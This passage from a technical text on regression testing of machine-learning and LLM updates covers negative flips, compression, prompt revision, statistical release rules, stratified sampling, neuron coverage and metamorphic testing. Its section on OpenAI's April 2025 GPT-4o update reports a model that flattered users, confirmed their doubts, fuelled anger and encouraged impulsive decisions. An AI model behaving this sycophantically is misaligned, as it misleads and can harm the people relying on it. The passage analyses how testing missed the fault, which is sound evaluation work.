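Yan and colleagues at Amazon found that retraining a model can cause negative flips even when the team intends no change. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If the old copy is right and the new one wrong on half of those images, replacing the old copy gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 greatly improved accuracy but still gave a negative flip rate of about 3%.

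They also introduced a relative rate for comparing updates with different error rates. It divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently, which is the baseline's accuracy times the candidate's error rate. For the road signs, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%, or 76 images, and the actual 40 negative flips are 53% of that. For two training runs of the smaller ResNet-18, the relative rate was 30%. Models that learn from the same data evidently share many mistakes, but the negative flip rate between those two runs was still 6.4%.

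In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to text classification. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Retraining with a different random seed gave an average negative flip rate of 4.3% over seven tasks, while average accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The highest rate, 11.4%, came from a task with only about 300 test examples. On the question pairs, a larger BERT model raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but had a negative flip rate of 2.8%, eight times the accuracy gain.

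### Compression with level accuracy

When engineers compress an LLM by storing its numbers in fewer bits, they usually check that its benchmark accuracy has not dropped. Dutta and colleagues tested six compression schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the intermediate results at 16, produced hardly any flips. Answers flipped on 12–30% of arithmetic problems that need several steps, compared with 2–4% of trivia questions.

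The gains nearly match the losses, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one, because wrong answers are less stable. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the most probable option led the second by 0.76 on average when the answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong, so the rounding errors from compression overturn a larger share of the wrong answers. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of the model's right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

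Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. A new version gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the 400 that the old version missed. If about half of those 53 changes, say 26, are to the correct option, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, even though 56 answers have switched between right and wrong. Choosing at random among the other three options would correct only a third of the changed wrong answers, but Dutta and colleagues find that the share is usually higher because the other options are not equally likely.

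A new version with the same benchmark accuracy may still be worse for users who ask different kinds of questions from those in the benchmark. When Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade longer conversations, the compressed models with many flips scored significantly worse than the originals.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed five open models to five lower levels of precision and tested them on four benchmarks. With one 4-bit scheme, Teuken-7B's accuracy on 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of its answers, or about 89, flipped. Roughly 46 of these must have gone from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right.

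They recommend measuring the distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

distance = ½ × (sum over all tokens of |baseline's probability − candidate's probability|)

For Teuken-7B, the distance was 0.56, which means that 56% of the probability had moved to other tokens. This is much higher than the 4.84% figure for answers, but the distance covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens irrelevant to choosing an option. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase the distance. They present it as a sign of how far the copy has moved from the original, and accept that it does not establish whether the answers are correct.

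### Revised prompts

Rewriting a prompt can cause just as many flips. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. They then compared the first prompt with the chosen one on questions that GPT-5 had not seen.

| Task and model | Test cases | Gained | Lost | Exact McNemar p-value |
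|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Exam questions in six subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | 0.3 |
| Recognising hearsay in US law, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | 1.0 |

We calculated the p-values from their counts. Only the first revision in the table gives good evidence of a real gain in accuracy. On the hearsay task, 17 of the 49 results changed, although the net loss was only one case.

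In the same study, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on the hearsay task rose by 20 points on the questions used to choose the prompt and by 2 points on unseen ones. In a separate trial, test accuracy was 95.3% when Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimizer the test questions as feedback and 73.4% when they withheld them. A team that tunes its prompt on the regression suite therefore needs other cases to check for regressions.

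### Predicting which cases will flip

If a team could tell in advance which requests were likely to flip, it could send them to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for a measurement that would predict this. They studied five updates within a model family:

- Qwen2 to Qwen2.5
- Qwen2.5 to Qwen3
- Llama 3 to Llama 3.1
- Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3
- Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2

These are all open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading commercial models. None used a separate reasoning phase. Sheng and Lu treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was much stronger. Each version answered each question once at temperature zero.

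The table gives the range of results over the five main updates. The last column gives the AUROC for predicting negative flips from the candidate's confidence, which is the probability it gave its own answer. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

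| Benchmark | Cases | Conditional negative flip rate | AUROC of the candidate's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 3,000 | 24.7–29.3% | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA (multiple choice, difficult science) | 448 | 29.4–47.2% | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 2.6–23.6% | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 5.2–55.2% | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 10.4–25.4% | 0.42–0.80 |
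| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 10.1–14.0% | 0.62–0.79 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, and all 30 had negative flips.

Sheng and Lu then tested whether other signals improved prediction beyond the candidate's confidence alone. Some signals came from a single version, such as the margin between its two best options or how widely it spread its attention over the input. Others compared the two versions. For example, likelihood drift is the difference between the probabilities they assign to the same text, and representation drift is the distance between their internal vectors for it. For each signal, Sheng and Lu fitted one statistical model using confidence alone and another using both confidence and the signal, then compared the two models' AUROC on held-out cases.

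No signal worked everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, confidence was the main predictor of negative flips. Adding the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the options raised the AUROC on MMLU-Pro by a further 0.13 to 0.18, but this difference nearly measures the flip itself, because any change of answer on a question the baseline got right is a negative flip. On MATH, likelihood drift on the candidate's text added 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the updates and almost nothing for the other two. On MBPP, it helped with four of the five. On HumanEval, its effect ranged from a gain of 0.22 to a loss of 0.11, though each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best single one.

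Low baseline confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but its predictions were close to chance on HumanEval, so negative flips are not simply the questions that were hard for the baseline.

These results depend on knowing which cases the baseline got right, which nobody knows in live use. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. When Sheng and Lu included all the cases, the AUROC of the candidate's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, it went from 0.80 to 0.76.

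They finally simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Random selection would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by the candidate's confidence | Accuracy change when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
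| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Using the old model fixes some negative flips but also brings back errors that the new one had corrected, which cancelled the benefit in two of the three trials. The gain on HumanEval was about three problems. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose beforehand would probably do worse. The team would also have to keep the old model running and, if it wanted to compare versions, use it on every request. The evidence so far justifies trying the method on one's own data, but hardly relying on it as a safeguard.

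### False flips

Some of the negative flips in a suite are not real regressions, and wrong labels are one cause. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 road-sign labels are wrong, and the baseline, which was trained on labels from the same people, repeats 12 of the mistakes. If the candidate names the true sign in 10 of those 12 images, then 10 of the 40 negative flips are actually improvements. The more accurate both versions are, the larger the share of flips that wrong labels can account for. People can check the 40 images by hand, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer. They should also check the 60 positive flips, since wrong labels can create those too.

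A case may also have several acceptable answers. If a photograph shows both a stop sign and a speed limit, and the label names only the stop sign, a candidate that names the speed limit counts as wrong. With LLMs, the marking program can also reject correct answers. For MATH, Sheng and Lu mark the last boxed answer or, if there is none, the last number in the text, so a candidate that gives the right number without a box and then mentions another number would fail. They also left out answers that hit the length limit, because marking those as wrong would have corrupted the flip counts.

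Lucky guesses also inflate the number of these regressions. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the baselines got only about 30% right. Some of those right answers were probably guesses, and a new guess has a 75% chance of being wrong. This may explain part of the high flip rates on that benchmark.

Finally, run-to-run variation creates false flips. If both versions of an LLM answer a question correctly with probability p, and their answers are independent, the chance of a negative flip is p × (1 − p). For p = 0.9 this is 9%, so a suite of 200 such questions would show about 18 negative flips even if nobody had changed the model. Testers can measure this effect by running the baseline twice and counting the flips between the two runs. Mitra and Mahmud re-ran an unchanged prompt on 42 cases and found one changed result, whereas revising a different starting prompt had changed ten.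 A single repeat is weak evidence, but it suggests that random variation does not explain most of those ten.

### Repeated sampling and the Reliable Change Index

A tester can check whether a new version does worse on a particular question by asking both versions the question several times and comparing their proportions of right answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) did this for 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

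He then applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error:

index = (candidate's proportion right − baseline's proportion right) / S

S is the standard error of the difference. To calculate it, Cacioli estimated each version's reliability, which is how closely the scores from half of the ten answers agreed with those from the other half. A version's measurement error is the standard deviation of its scores over all questions, times the square root of (1 − reliability). S is the square root of the sum of the two versions' squared measurement errors. An index below −1.96 means a reliable deterioration, and one above 1.96 means a reliable improvement.

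For the Llama pair, S was 0.085. If a question drops from nine correct answers in ten to seven, the index is −0.2/0.085, or about −2.4, which counts as a reliable deterioration. If it drops from nine to eight, the index is about −1.2, and the change may be due to chance.

By this measure, the newer Llama version did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and better on 11.0%, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The newer Qwen version did worse on 12.7% and better on 15.3%, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen3 at law, so a team that uses a model in one field should check its results in that field separately. The Llama figures are uncertain because Cacioli gives the number of changed questions as 426 in one place and implies 591 in another.

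Another weakness of the index for regression testing is that it uses the same S for every question, although answers vary most when a model is right about half of the time. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more correct answers about half of the time. That difference would be counted as a reliable change even though the chance of a correct answer had stayed the same. Cacioli acknowledges that one S for all questions is an approximation, but says that using separate values by difficulty produced an even larger number of reliable changes. Small changes on such questions may still be due to chance. A difference of five or more would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, and half of the changed Llama questions in the smaller count moved by at least that much.

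For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with single answers at temperature zero. The single answers flipped on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) had no reliable change. They did not flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had a reliable change. Some of this disagreement comes from the temperature rather than the number of answers. A model that has gone from 90% to 60% right at a temperature of 0.7 may still give the right answer every time at zero. Testers should therefore use the temperature at which the product will run.

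Repeating only the cases that flipped takes fewer runs than repeating the whole suite, and it removes many false flips. However, it misses cases that became less reliable but happened to come out right in the first run. Cases where a wrong answer would have serious consequences are worth repeating whether or not they flipped.

### Training that reduces flips

A team that trains its own model can try to prevent negative flips. Keeping the old model would prevent them all but forgo any improvement. Yan and colleagues instead use focal distillation, which adds a penalty during training that pulls the candidate towards the baseline, mainly where the baseline was right.

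penalty = sum over the training cases of (α + β × [baseline right]) × (distance between the two models' scores)

The bracket is 1 if the baseline was right and 0 otherwise. With the paper's preferred values, α = 1 and β = 5, a case that the baseline got right has six times the weight of one that it got wrong. Between two training runs of ResNet-18, this weighting reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. In an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, it reduced the flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%, which loses about a seventh of the accuracy gained from the larger model.

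Another method averages the scores of several separately trained models, which evens out the differences between them. With 16 ResNet-18 models in both the old and new versions, the flip rate was 1.7%, and accuracy also improved. But the product then has to run 16 models for every image, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

In Xie and colleagues' text experiments, a similar form of distillation reduced the average negative flip rate from 4.3% to 3.0% when they retrained the same BERT model, and a vote among five models reduced it to 1.9%. When they moved to the larger BERT, distillation did better than voting, with an average rate of 2.9% compared with 3.6%. On one large task, however, retraining with distillation raised the rate from 3.6% to 4.3%. A team that uses either method still has to count the flips afterwards and test separately whether the new model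 has become more sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

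## What a sample of test cases can show

On a suite of 2,000 images, the updated road-sign classifier got 40 wrong that its baseline had got right. That count is exact for the suite, but the manufacturer wants to know how often such regressions will occur on the road. Whether the suite can be used to estimate that rate depends on how the testers chose the images.

### Random samples and collected failures

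To infer a failure rate from a test suite, one has to assume that its cases are independent draws from the operational distribution, meaning the inputs the component receives in use, at their real frequencies. If the camera records 10% of its signs at night, each draw should have a 10% chance of being a night-time image. Usama and Qadir (2026) make this assumption for LLM updates in *Where Did the Update Go?* and also require that nobody has used the cases to train the update or to choose between candidates.

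Developers build many regression suites by adding a case whenever a user reports a fault, so that they will notice if the fault returns. Such a suite does that job well. If the candidate fails 3 of 50 cases, the developers know which three to look at. But the 6% doesn't estimate how often the component will fail in use, because the suite doesn't match the mix of inputs that users send. It may be too high, since the cases were hard ones, or too low, since the developers have already repaired the component on exactly these inputs.

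Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, allow verification data to include cases that engineers picked for a verification aim. A team can keep these cases in the same suite as randomly sampled ones if it labels each kind and calculates rates from the random cases only.

Camera images from the same drive are often not independent. Suppose the 2,000 images come from 100 drives, 20 from each. A dirty lens that spoils one image from a drive probably spoils others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of images per drive and ρ is the correlation between results within a drive. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 2,000 images give an estimate about as precise as 190 independent images would. The calculations below assume independent images.

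### Upper bounds from clean runs

A component that sometimes fails can still pass every case in a suite. If it fails on a share p of operational inputs, it passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. A component with a failure rate above this bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

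| Cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

So if a classifier gets all 2,000 images right, and 100 of them show snow, the manufacturer can claim a failure rate below 0.15% overall but only below about 3% in snow. Even 0.15% is a weak claim for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, because it allows nearly three wrong answers a minute. Testing alone can rarely show a failure rate below one in a million, because someone must collect and label three million independent cases and the component must pass them all. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

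The number of test cases needed therefore depends on the worst failure the component might produce. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) sets a separate tolerated probability for each critical class of failure instead of one accuracy figure. Suppose a company can accept a clumsy answer from its customer assistant once in 100 requests but an unauthorised refund only once in 100,000. It needs about 300 test cases without a failure to support the first limit and about 300,000 to support the second.

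When some cases have failed, the team can calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. For 40 negative flips among the 1,900 images that the baseline got right, Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 1.55% to 2.85%. Out of 100,000 signs that the baseline would read correctly, the candidate would probably misread between 1,550 and 2,850.

### Non-inferiority

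Teams often compare two versions with a significance test, such as McNemar's, and release the candidate if the test finds no significant drop. This rule is easier to pass with less data. Suppose the suite has 100 night-time images, and the candidate loses three that the baseline got right and gains two. The exact McNemar p-value is 1.0, so there is no sign of a difference. But the estimate is very imprecise:

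standard error = √(losses + gains − (gains − losses)²/n) / n = √(5 − 0.01) / 100 = 2.2 percentage points

The measured change is −1 point. The lower 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors below that, at −4.7 points, so the data are compatible with the candidate being nearly five points worse at night.

The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the candidate is worse than the baseline by at least a set margin. The team releases the candidate only if the test rejects this hypothesis, which requires the lower confidence limit for the difference in performance (candidate minus baseline) to be above the negative of the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends using knowledge of the application to choose a margin small enough that any loss below it would not matter in practice. The team has to set the margin before seeing the results.

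With a margin of two points, the road-sign candidate passes on the whole suite, where its lower limit is a gain of 0.2 points. It fails on the night-time images, but this shows only that 100 images are too few, not that the candidate is worse at night. If the two versions were equally accurate and exactly one of them was correct on 5% of images, the team would need about 770 night-time images, using the same images for both versions, for an 80% chance of passing. With a separate sample for each version, it would need about 1,470 images per version, because differences between the samples would add noise.

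In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both rules and a third that only checks whether the measured loss is within the tolerance. They ran 20,000 trials with 512 examples per slice. In each trial, one slice had a true loss of 0.022, above the tolerance of 0.02, so releasing the candidate was always a mistake. Any other slices had improved. The table gives the share of trials in which each rule released the candidate.

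| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority shown on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The harm in this simulation barely exceeded the tolerance, so a test cannot be expected to detect it reliably. But the rules also give different results when the harm is large. For a true loss of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the second rule releases the candidate 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

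The stricter rule also blocks good updates. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on real classifiers of handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because there was too little data, even when the update had raised average accuracy.

Equivalence tests apply the same logic in both directions, so the difference must lie within a margin on either side of zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in LLMs that mark essays, and none passed the equivalence test. For the change between two Llama models, the interval for the difference in a measure of scoring agreement ran from −0.013 to +0.030. A significance test would have found no significant difference, but the data were too imprecise to show that the two versions agreed equally well. All five changes also shifted how severely the model marked. A team that uses an LLM as its oracle should therefore keep that LLM's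 version fixed while comparing candidates, or the comparison will mix the effects of two updates.

### Many slices and repeated attempts

A team that tests 50 slices for a drop, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95^50, if the slices are independent). The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of slices, so the team flags a slice only if its p-value is below 0.1%.

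This suits a team looking for slices to investigate. As a release rule it makes matters worse, because stopping a release now takes stronger evidence of harm in any one slice. That is why the middle row of the simulation rises from 92.7% to 99.7% as slices are added.

A non-inferiority rule that requires every slice to pass needs no such correction. If the candidate is truly worse on one slice than the margin allows, it can be accepted only if it passes the test on that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other slices there are. But safe candidates fail more often. If a safe candidate had a 95% chance of passing on each of 32 independent slices, it would pass on all of them only 19% of the time.

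Trying many candidates on one suite calls for a correction. Each time developers adjust a failed candidate and rerun the suite, they get another chance to pass by luck, and they also learn which cases to work on. Zhang and colleagues simulated only the effect of luck. They tested 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance, on the same number of examples and released any that passed at the 5% level. At least one harmful candidate was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

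Another valid procedure is to fix the order of the candidates beforehand, test each at the 5% significance level and stop at the first failure. Developers who repair a candidate after a failure need fresh cases or a plan for repeated testing made in advance. A team therefore needs a suite that developers can see and run daily, and a second sample reserved for the release decision.

Watching results as they come in and stopping at a good moment causes the same inflation. Usama and Qadir use a bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops. After t cases without a failure, their formula reduces to

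p = 1 − (0.05/(t + 1))^(1/t)

For 100 clean cases, this bound is 7.3%, compared with 2.95% when the sample size is fixed in advance. For 2,000, it is 0.53% instead of 0.15%. To show a rate of at most 5%, a tester needs at least 158 clean cases with this bound and 59 with the fixed-sample bound.

### Updates meant to change some answers

Usama and Qadir designed their method for updates with a declared purpose, such as better answers to medical questions. An overall limit on changed answers would reject such an update for the changes it was meant to make. Before training, the developer states which inputs the update should affect and publishes a cryptographic hash of the statement, so that nobody can change it later without being detected. The tester then runs both versions on real traffic and counts changed decisions on all other inputs, which Usama and Qadir call leakage. The test needs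 no labels because it only compares the two versions' outputs.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not keep changes within the declared region. In LoRA updates for a subject area or a policy, which train a small set of added weights, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside it. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, but an accuracy check would have passed it because accuracy there rose by 1.1 points.

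When Usama and Qadir also trained the candidates to repeat the old model's decisions on unlabelled prompts, leakage fell far enough that a few hundred to a few thousand test cases could show it was below 5%. This worked for multiple-choice decisions. In open-ended chat, no update passed, and just running the unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of its replies.

### Choosing cases when a full run costs too much

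Labelling a test case often takes more work than running it, but a team looking for negative flips can do without most labels, because a negative flip can occur only where the two versions give different answers. In the road-sign example, they differ on at most 140 of the 2,000 images, so a person needs to label only those. With the effort needed to label all 2,000, the team could run both versions on more than 28,000 unlabelled images and label the disagreements. Usama and Qadir describe a concurrent method, DISCERN, that works this way.

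When running the component is the expensive part, testers can use stratified sampling. They divide the inputs into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by how common each group is in use:

overall failure rate = sum over the groups of (share of the group in use × failure rate in the group)

Suppose 90% of signs appear by day and 10% at night, and the team tests 1,000 images of each. The classifier fails on 10 of the day images (1%) and 80 of the night images (8%). The raw failure rate in the suite is 4.5%, but the estimate for the road is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. Its standard error is 0.30 percentage points, about the same as a simple random sample of 2,000 would give. But the estimate for night driving is much more precise, because a random sample would have included only about 200 night images.

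Reweighting can also correct estimates from an existing suite whose proportions are wrong or out of date. Each case receives a weight equal to its group's share of actual use divided by the group's share of the suite. The estimate becomes less reliable when a group has few cases in the suite. If ten snow images stand for 5% of all driving, each failure among them moves the overall estimate by half a percentage point. If the suite has no snow images, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

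A third approach is to run the cases whose results are most likely to have got worse. No single signal reliably predicts negative flips across tasks, according to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The tester also can't estimate the overall failure rate from these cases without knowing how likely each one was to be picked.

*CASPER*, published in August 2026, uses a four-step method to rank whole slices instead of single cases. The system under test was mini-swe-agent, a program in which an LLM repairs software faults by issuing commands. The test suite was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

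1. Run the baseline on the whole suite and extract ten measurements from each log, such as the share of steps that the agent spent on testing and how often it edited the same file.
2. Divide the suite into slices with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate divisions and keeps the best. A good slice contains cases with similar measurements and the same result, either nearly all solved or nearly all failed.
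3. Run the candidate on one to four cases from each slice.
4. From the change in failures and the share of the slice that was run, have a classifier trained on other updates predict whether the slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. List the slices predicted to be worse first.

The search produced 52 or 60 slices, each with 5 to 19 cases. On average, 97–98% of the cases in a slice had the same result, compared with 74–84% for two standard clustering methods. The scores in the table measure how early the worse slices appear in the ranking, averaged over all possible stopping points.

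| Change | Issues solved before and after | Slices that got worse | Score, random order | Score, 1 case per slice | Score, 4 cases per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| First prompt revision | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
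| Second prompt revision | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Across all settings, the scores were 7.7% to 49.5% higher than with a random order. Running one case from each of the 52 slices covers about a tenth of the suite. Running four from each takes 208 runs, or 42% of the suite, so getting the better results saves much less testing.

The method would probably do less well in practice. The scores are for the best of 12 variants, chosen after the results were known. For the Claude update with three cases per slice, the worst variant scored 0.37, below a random order. The scores also come from subsets in which half the slices had got worse, whereas only 7 of the 52 real slices got worse in that update.

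The definition of "worse" is also loose, since any rise in failures counts, even one more in a slice of five. Because the search favours slices in which the baseline solved everything, many slices can't improve, and some would probably look worse if the same version ran again. *CASPER* seems most useful for deciding where to look first, followed by a full run before release.

### Neuron coverage

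Programmers judge a conventional test suite partly by code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In a network of six neurons, coverage is 67% if four exceed a threshold of 0, but 17% if only one exceeds a threshold of 0.75.

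*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a much better measure of thoroughness than code coverage, because it varies with the network and the inputs. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached between 57.7% and 83.6% neuron coverage in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. If so few inputs can nearly maximize neuron coverage, it does not help testers choose between a suite of 100 cases and one of 10,000.

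The more serious objection is that test suites with higher coverage do not seem to find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They altered images with two standard attack algorithms, which search for small changes that cause errors, and added a term that pushed the images to activate more neurons. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of errors exposed in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

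"Errors" in that study were successful attacks, a special kind of fault. For ordinary inputs, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images. A short paper presented at the software engineering conference ICSE (2019) attributes the earlier successes to the search for adversarial inputs, which probably found the faults while high coverage merely accompanied it. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

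Newer measures also have problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined NLC, which is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Adding tests can lower it. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The inventors of NLC proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

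In regression testing, a coverage figure for the baseline does not carry over to the candidate, because retraining changes what the neurons respond to. Coverage figures also don't include how often different inputs occur in use, which any estimate of a failure rate requires.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing on a large sample from real use can still miss a regression if the oracle does not detect it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The next day it began restoring the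 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new version of its model. Results were generally good on test sets for mathematics, programming, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this. OpenAI released the version on the basis of the test-set and A/B results, and later called that the wrong decision.

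None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, to the training signal.

The A/B test used real requests from real users, so its sampling was close to what the statistics require. But its measures of quality were ratings, preferences and amount of use, and people may well give a good rating to an answer that flatters them. More users would have made the estimate of approval more precise without revealing the fault. The 3/n bound has the same limit, because it covers only what the oracle classifies as a failure.

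OpenAI has since said that it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations, and that it could block a launch if testers' impressions suggested behaviour problems, even when the measurements looked good.

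## Testing with perturbed inputs

Each case in a regression suite tests one exact input. If the road-sign classifier reads a photograph of a stop sign correctly, that result covers only that photograph, with its particular light, angle and background. The classifier must also read the same sign in fog, through a scratched lens or from half a metre further left. Changing an existing case in a known way takes less work than photographing all these variants. The changed case usually needs no new label, because the change either leaves the right answer the same or alters it predictably.

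Testers may perturb inputs to check a rule about how the output should change, to simulate conditions that occur in use, or to find the perturbation that degrades the output most.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

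R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the component, x₁ the original input and x₂ the changed one. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two outputs should be the same. Under other relations, the output should change. If a tester mirrors a picture of a "turn left" sign, the classifier should output "turn right".

A tester can detect an error by comparing a model's answers to an input and a paraphrase of it, without knowing the right answer to either. Cho and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" to the original pair and "entailment" to a paraphrase, so at least one answer must be wrong.

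Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 561,000 tests on three models, all now superseded. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation, but the rate for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Because the original inputs came from labelled data sets, the team could also compare the relations with an ordinary check against labels. In about 11% of the tests, the model answered the original correctly but broke the relation, so a label check on the original would have missed the fault. In about 27%, the relation held although the original answer was wrong, because a model can pass this kind of test by making the same mistake on both inputs.

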